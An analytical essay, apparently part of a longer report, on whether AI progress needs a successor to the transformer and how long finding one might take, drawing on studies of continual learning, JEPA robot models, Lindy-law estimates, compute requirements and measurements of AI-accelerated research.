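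In 2026, Altman bet in front of students that an undiscovered architecture would bring a gain as big as the transformer's over the LSTM, and he suggested using AI to look for it. He did not identify anything a transformer cannot do, but the size of the gain he expects makes the bet testable in principle. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the earlier gain was a factor of about 350 in compute at 2023 budgets, and no published successor to the transformer has shown a saving close to that for language.

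In comparing transformers with recurrent networks, Llion Jones is mainly worried about where researchers direct their effort. One could reply that refinements to the transformer have already been useful, and that some have brought recurrence back. The comparison will remain untested until a much better design appears.

Sutskever made a more specific prediction at a conference in late 2024. According to Dubach, he said pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. It had not ended by early 2026, when larger pretraining runs were still bringing gains, according to SemiAnalysis. His broader complaint that models generalise poorly is still unresolved, but it mostly concerns training.

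### Weights that stop changing

Critics often complain that a language model stops learning when its developer releases it. The newsletter Transformer describes the model's weights as frozen in time, whereas people keep learning from what happens to them. The obvious remedy is to keep training the model, but a network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

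A network with two weights can lose one fact while learning another, even when it could store both. Suppose the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 0), using the weights (2, 0). It must now learn to output 5 for (1, 1). Training on the new example alone raises both weights equally, to (3.5, 1.5), which makes the new output correct but changes the old one from 2 to 3.5. Training on both examples leads to the weights (2, 3), which give both outputs correctly, so the loss came from the order in which the network learned the two facts.

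Forgetting isn't specific to transformers. *CLaaS* (2026), which trains models on feedback from their own use, traces research on the problem back to 1989, 28 years before the transformer. It lists partial remedies, such as mixing old examples into the training data or training only a small set of added weights. But it cites evidence that forgetting gets worse in larger language models, so making models larger may not solve the problem.

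Developers also have practical reasons to avoid changing a released model's weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating such a model is losing its certification, not the computing time. Safety reviews, benchmark results and integration tests apply to one particular set of weights, so an update makes them out of date, and a new architecture would not change that.

The strongest reply to the complaint is that models can learn from their input without changing their weights. They can use a manual, notes from earlier sessions or a worked example. This covers a lot of what an employee learns in a first week. The reply is less convincing for skills that take months of practice, because the model has to fit the record of that practice into its input and reread it every time.

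### Learning from little experience

Critics also say that models need far too much data. Transformer cites Waymo's 200 million miles of driving and its writer's 50 hours of practice. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's miles would take 8 million hours, about 160,000 times as long. This ratio exaggerates the gap, because Waymo's total keeps growing as its cars carry passengers and is not the amount the software needed to learn to drive. A teenager also starts with years of experience of seeing and moving.

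Architecture affects how much data a network needs. For example, one hybrid matched the Vision Transformer with one twenty-third of the images. That saving is large but far smaller than a factor of 160,000. The hybrid also relied on assumptions about images, and nobody has found equally useful assumptions for learning in general.

Recent tests are evidence against the strong claim that these models cannot learn from little experience at all. GPT-6 Astra did much better at simulated robot tasks after a single worked example, and the leading models can now handle most of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments. Both results came after vast amounts of training, so neither shows that a model starting from scratch could learn as efficiently as a child.

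### Cause and effect, and LeCun's alternative

LeCun's main objection is that language models lack a good model of how actions change the world. Watching alone often leaves causes unclear. For example, in recordings of a kitchen, the light on an electric kettle always comes on before the water boils. Someone has to unscrew the bulb to check that the light isn't heating the water. Any architecture trained only on such recordings would have this problem, because it comes from the data. Reinforcement learning and tools give language models some chance to act and see the consequences, mostly in software.

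LeCun proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel or word. To predict where a ball will land, for example, a model doesn't need to predict the exact position of each leaf on a tree. Transformer reports that LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is working towards models of this kind that can predict the effects of actions in general.

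The best-known version is V-JEPA 2, from a team at Meta that included LeCun. Despite the word "architecture" in the name, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used transformers throughout. They trained the model in two stages and then used it to plan:

1. Software cuts a video into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels over two frames and hides some of them. An encoder, which is a vision transformer with up to a billion weights, turns the visible blocks into vectors. A smaller vision transformer predicts the vectors of the hidden blocks. The training data include more than a million hours of video.
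2. The researchers freeze the encoder and train another transformer, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It predicts the vectors of the next frame from the current frame and the robot's movement.
3. To act, the robot receives a picture of the goal. The model imagines the results of hundreds of possible movements, refines the most promising ones, carries out the best and plans again.

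In the first stage, the encoder could make every prediction perfect but useless by giving every video the same vector. To prevent this, the targets come from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow the first one's and are not directly updated to reduce the prediction error.

Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that they had trained further on recordings from the same collection:

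| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion weights. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up and place an object. This supports LeCun's view that predicting abstract descriptions can be more useful for planning than generating video. But the models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The researchers also had to help V-JEPA 2 by finding a suitable camera position through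 trial and error and, for picking and placing, by supplying pictures of two intermediate goals.

Its successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), does not use the intermediate pictures. Zholus and colleagues trained vision transformers with 22 million to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Given a single picture of the goal, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked up and placed one in 27%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same tasks, but it received written instructions, and Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly.

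LeCun's alternative has therefore become another case of scaling a transformer. RoboJEPA's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, and a curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion weights closely predicted the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until training compute reached about 10²² operations. These results do not test LeCun's full proposal, which *VJEPA* (2026) describes as a hierarchy of predictions over several timescales. That hierarchy may require a different kind of network.

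The first RoboJEPA models were also close to the lowest error that their fitted curve allowed, but that minimum was not a fixed limit of the architecture. Zholus and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the last phase of training, so that the models practised predicting ten steps ahead instead of two and saw some sharper images. The estimated minimum error fell, and larger models became reliably better at steering around obstacles.

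## If a new architecture is needed, how long would progress wait?

Suppose the critics are right that some important ability requires a design nobody has built yet. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks many people are wrong to infer from this that human-level AI is too far off to worry about, and he estimates how long the wait would be.

He first asks how new the design would have to be. He compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree on which today's chatbots are close relatives, and asks where human-level AI would branch off. He expects it to use neural networks, because the brain is one. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, which he says began in 2010. LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the language model, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Depending on the critic, the field needs an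 invention as big as the transformer or as big as deep learning itself.

### The Lindy estimate

To estimate each wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The rule follows from the assumption that we are looking at a random moment in the design's reign. If the design has S years left, the share of its reign that has already passed is t/(t + S), and this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The design lasts more than s further years if the share is below t/(t + s), so

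P(more than s further years) = t/(t + s)

The transformer has stood for nine years. Setting 9/(9 + s) equal to 1/2 gives s = 9, an even chance of a successor within nine years. Setting it equal to 3/4 gives s = 3, a 25% chance within three. Deep learning has stood for 16 years, so its waits are longer:

| Chance that a successor has appeared | Wait for a successor to the transformer | Wait for a successor to deep learning |
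|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander bases his case on the 25% row. He argues that even someone who insists that a new paradigm is needed should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about how long people who expect no new paradigm think human-level AI will take. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the transformer will have no successor for more than 27 years. His argument is a good one against being confident that the wait will be long, but it doesn't justify confidence in a short wait either.

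### How far to trust the rule

The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the latest paradigm is the step-by-step reasoning of 2024, t is 2 years, and there is a 25% chance of a successor within eight months. If the relevant design is the neural network, which Alexander dates to the 1950s, t and the median wait are both about 70 years. If a hybrid such as Kimi K3 counts as a new architecture, the next one has already arrived.

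There are also too few past cases to show whether the rule's probabilities are accurate. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries has only four gaps since 1967: 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. In 2009, when multi-layer networks had been the latest paradigm for 42 years, a forecaster using the rule would have given a new one a 2% chance of arriving the following year. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010. In 2016, when deep learning was six years old, the forecaster would have given a successor a one in seven chance of arriving within a year, and the transformer appeared in 2017. The list probably also includes recent steps that someone writing in 2050 would leave out, which would make the gaps seem to shrink.

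The rule doesn't account for how many people are searching. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every three years. If they do one unit of work in the first three years, they do two in the next three and four in the three after that, for a total of seven over nine years. They do eight in the following three years. If the rule holds for work instead of time, the median wait is the time it takes to do another seven units, which is just under three years instead of nine.

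But the easiest discoveries usually come first. Alexander thinks the two effects roughly cancel in most fields, so advances come at fairly constant intervals. In the example, the next discovery would take nine years if it needed 56 units of work (8 + 16 + 32), eight times as much as researchers did in the previous nine years. Because AI research has grown unusually fast and AI systems are starting to contribute to it, he expects a shorter wait than the rule predicts and treats the rule as an upper bound.

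That would be right if the new researchers were looking for new designs. Lu, Bao and colleagues found that computer-science papers have converged on a narrower set of terms, which suggests that many of the new researchers are not. The number of people looking for a replacement architecture may have grown much more slowly than the field.

### Would progress resume where it stopped?

A new architecture is of little use until someone has trained a large model with it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute.

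A rough calculation supports him. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 2023 training budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation was 325 times larger. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, an increase of that size takes about four years, though a company that already owns the chips would not have to wait.

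Alexander writes that new paradigms have let scaling continue in the past, once the old one could no longer turn compute into results efficiently. He argues that laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If they stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have. Progress would then continue from where it stopped, at the old rate. He concludes that extrapolating the current trend is the best way to forecast AI, even if language models cannot reach human-level AI.

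This claim fits poorly with the Lindy estimate. The nine-year median is the wait for a new invention, whereas a few months is the time needed to choose among existing ones. If the successor still has to be invented when language models stop improving, the delay could last years. Later progress could make up part of the delay, since three more years of growth at the old rate would give the successor 69 times as much compute to start with. But investors may not keep paying for that growth if new models are no better than old ones.

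Choosing and scaling up an existing proposal may take more than a few months. Developers took until 2022 to learn how to divide compute between a transformer's size and its training data. Gundlach and colleagues think finding the best way to scale another architecture might take a similar effort. The new architecture would also have to run well on chips designed with transformers in mind.

There is also no strong reason to expect progress under a new architecture to continue at the old rate. The transformer gained more from each added unit of compute than the LSTM did, so replacing the LSTM raised the rate of improvement as well as the level of performance. A successor could raise the rate again, and extrapolating from transformers would then underestimate later progress.

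### Would anyone recognise the successor?

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer. They therefore describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new designs. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly one change of architecture, and their calculation stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

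They also warn that researchers could overlook a better design because its advantage appears only at scale. Consider an invented successor that needs twice as much compute as a transformer at 10¹⁸ operations, but whose relative efficiency grows 1.9-fold with each factor of ten, as the transformer's did against the LSTM:

| Training compute | Successor's compute-equivalent gain over the transformer |
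|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.95 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 6.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 24 |
| 10²⁶ | 85 |

A researcher who tests only at 10¹⁸ operations would discard the most valuable design in years. Training several sizes would show that the new design's loss falls faster with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer using very small networks. But they already knew which design to examine. Someone comparing a hundred candidates has less compute for each, and small differences in slope are hard to distinguish from the effects of poor settings.

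The transformer is the best-measured example of an improvement that depends on scale, and its advantage over the LSTM was already clear in tiny networks, so people could spot it early. Designs that look worse at small scale but better at large scale may exist, but they would be missing from the historical record.

Forethought points out that growing compute makes such designs easier to find. It argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would obviously beat the LSTM in 2026, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. Researchers with larger experiments therefore need less skill to recognise a good idea. A later discovery also brings a larger immediate gain. In the invented example, a company that finds the successor when its budget is 10²⁴ operations immediately gains a factor of 24, and one that finds it at 10²⁶ gains a factor of 85. The second company misses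 the benefit in the years between, but it ends up with the same model as if it had known about the successor all along.

If compute stopped growing, this help would disappear. Forethought compares efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growing compute, using figures from before Gundlach and colleagues revised their paper. By those figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, but the same improvements would have raised it only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of the slower gain would still have come from the transformer. Forethought says the future could be better than this because each new level of compute may make a different set of improvements worthwhile, and nobody knows how valuable those beyond today's budgets are.

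### How much compute does an invention need?

Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. The improvements cover data handling, training methods and the use of many chips at once, as well as architecture. To gauge what these inventions had required, he estimated the compute and hardware used for the experiments in each original paper.

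Many of the 36 improvements needed little computation. The transformer's 4 × 10¹⁹ operations would take one modern H100 chip, running at 40% of its capacity, about 28 hours. Nine improvements needed hardly any computation, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and nobody had to train a full model to check the result. Some of these nine still needed many chips. ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among chips, used almost 600 times as much hardware capacity as the transformer paper.

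Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow research dramatically.

However, developing new improvements is taking more computation. Among those that needed substantial computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues, the median improvement will need about 10²⁴ operations in 2028, 25,000 times as many as the transformer did. Experiments of that size would be too large for most universities, though still far smaller than the largest training runs.

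These figures also leave out most of the search for each improvement. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced it, so failed attempts and later tests at larger scale are missing. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so the figures may overstate how much was needed.

Barnett and Gundlach and colleagues seem to disagree about whether limits on compute would slow progress because they measure progress differently. Barnett counts inventions, so the transformer is one of 36, while Gundlach and colleagues weigh inventions by how much they improved efficiency, so the transformer accounts for most of the total. Under a tight compute limit, someone could still have invented the transformer, but its advantage over the LSTM would have stayed near a factor of 10 instead of growing to several hundred.

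### Who is looking?

At least one leading laboratory is looking for a successor to the transformer while language models are still improving. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, to lead its architecture research, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. He had also jointly led Google's Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*.

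Shazeer's appointment partly counts against Alexander's view that laboratories will not pursue new paradigms while the old one works. *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”* (龙玥) reports that he will both explore new architectures and develop the transformer further. OpenAI has not said how it will divide its compute between the two. Getting compute can be difficult even inside a rich company. Former Google employees said researchers there had to navigate internal politics for it, according to Hindustan Times.

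Several smaller companies, including LeCun's AMI Labs and Pathway, are betting on alternatives. If a new architecture's advantage appears only at scale, these companies will struggle to demonstrate it until they can afford large training runs. A laboratory like OpenAI can already afford them, but it has working products built on the existing design and less reason to take the risk.

### Can AI shorten the search?

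AI agents can already choose experiments well on small research problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or pretraining a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same one for all 20, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. At 40% of the chip's capacity, the full 40 hours provides about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, slightly more than the whole transformer paper required.

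Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human expert on each task, using 24 experts in all and at least two per task. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours of computing and the model reaches it after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert.

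The quality of models' final results, regardless of the time taken, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Models are therefore getting much faster at reaching results that experts can reach, while their best results improve at about the old pace. Both speed and quality help in a search for a new architecture, but quality matters more if the successor is something no expert has found.

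The agents showed little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 submissions by whether they tuned a known method, combined known methods, modified one, or contained an invented component. None contained an invented component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts' submissions didn't either; 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. The tasks rewarded a good score within days, so nobody had much reason to try something radical. Even the transformer might not have counted as containing an invented component, since researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks.

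Other weaknesses are more directly relevant to judging new designs. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored improvements smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is closer to real research, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be certain. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so the test does not show whether a model would think of replacing self-attention.

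Companies still seem to have people set their research agendas. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how agents choose experiments, cites an assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to do this. In the study's own tests, a team of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent on average.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Unlike the measured rise in scores, that attribution is a judgement that outsiders can't easily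 check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based a prediction on these findings. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, the group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and a fuller model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

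Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large acceleration by November 2026 was less than 4%. The miss shows how fast AI-assisted research has moved and that their models did not describe the process well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

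If AI only made the search for a new architecture 1.7 times as fast, Alexander's nine-year median would fall to 5.3 years and his three-year figure to 1.8. But METR measured progress on benchmarks, which can come from better data or post-training. Nobody has measured the speed of the search for architectures. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the nine-year figure will no longer be a useful guide, because the amount of research done in a year will change completely.

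A sceptic can accept all of these measurements and still reject the forecast, because transformers may lack an ability that original research requires. In that case, people would still have to invent the architecture that replaces them. Even then, agents that test an idea at a small fraction of the cost of an expert would let those people try far more ideas.
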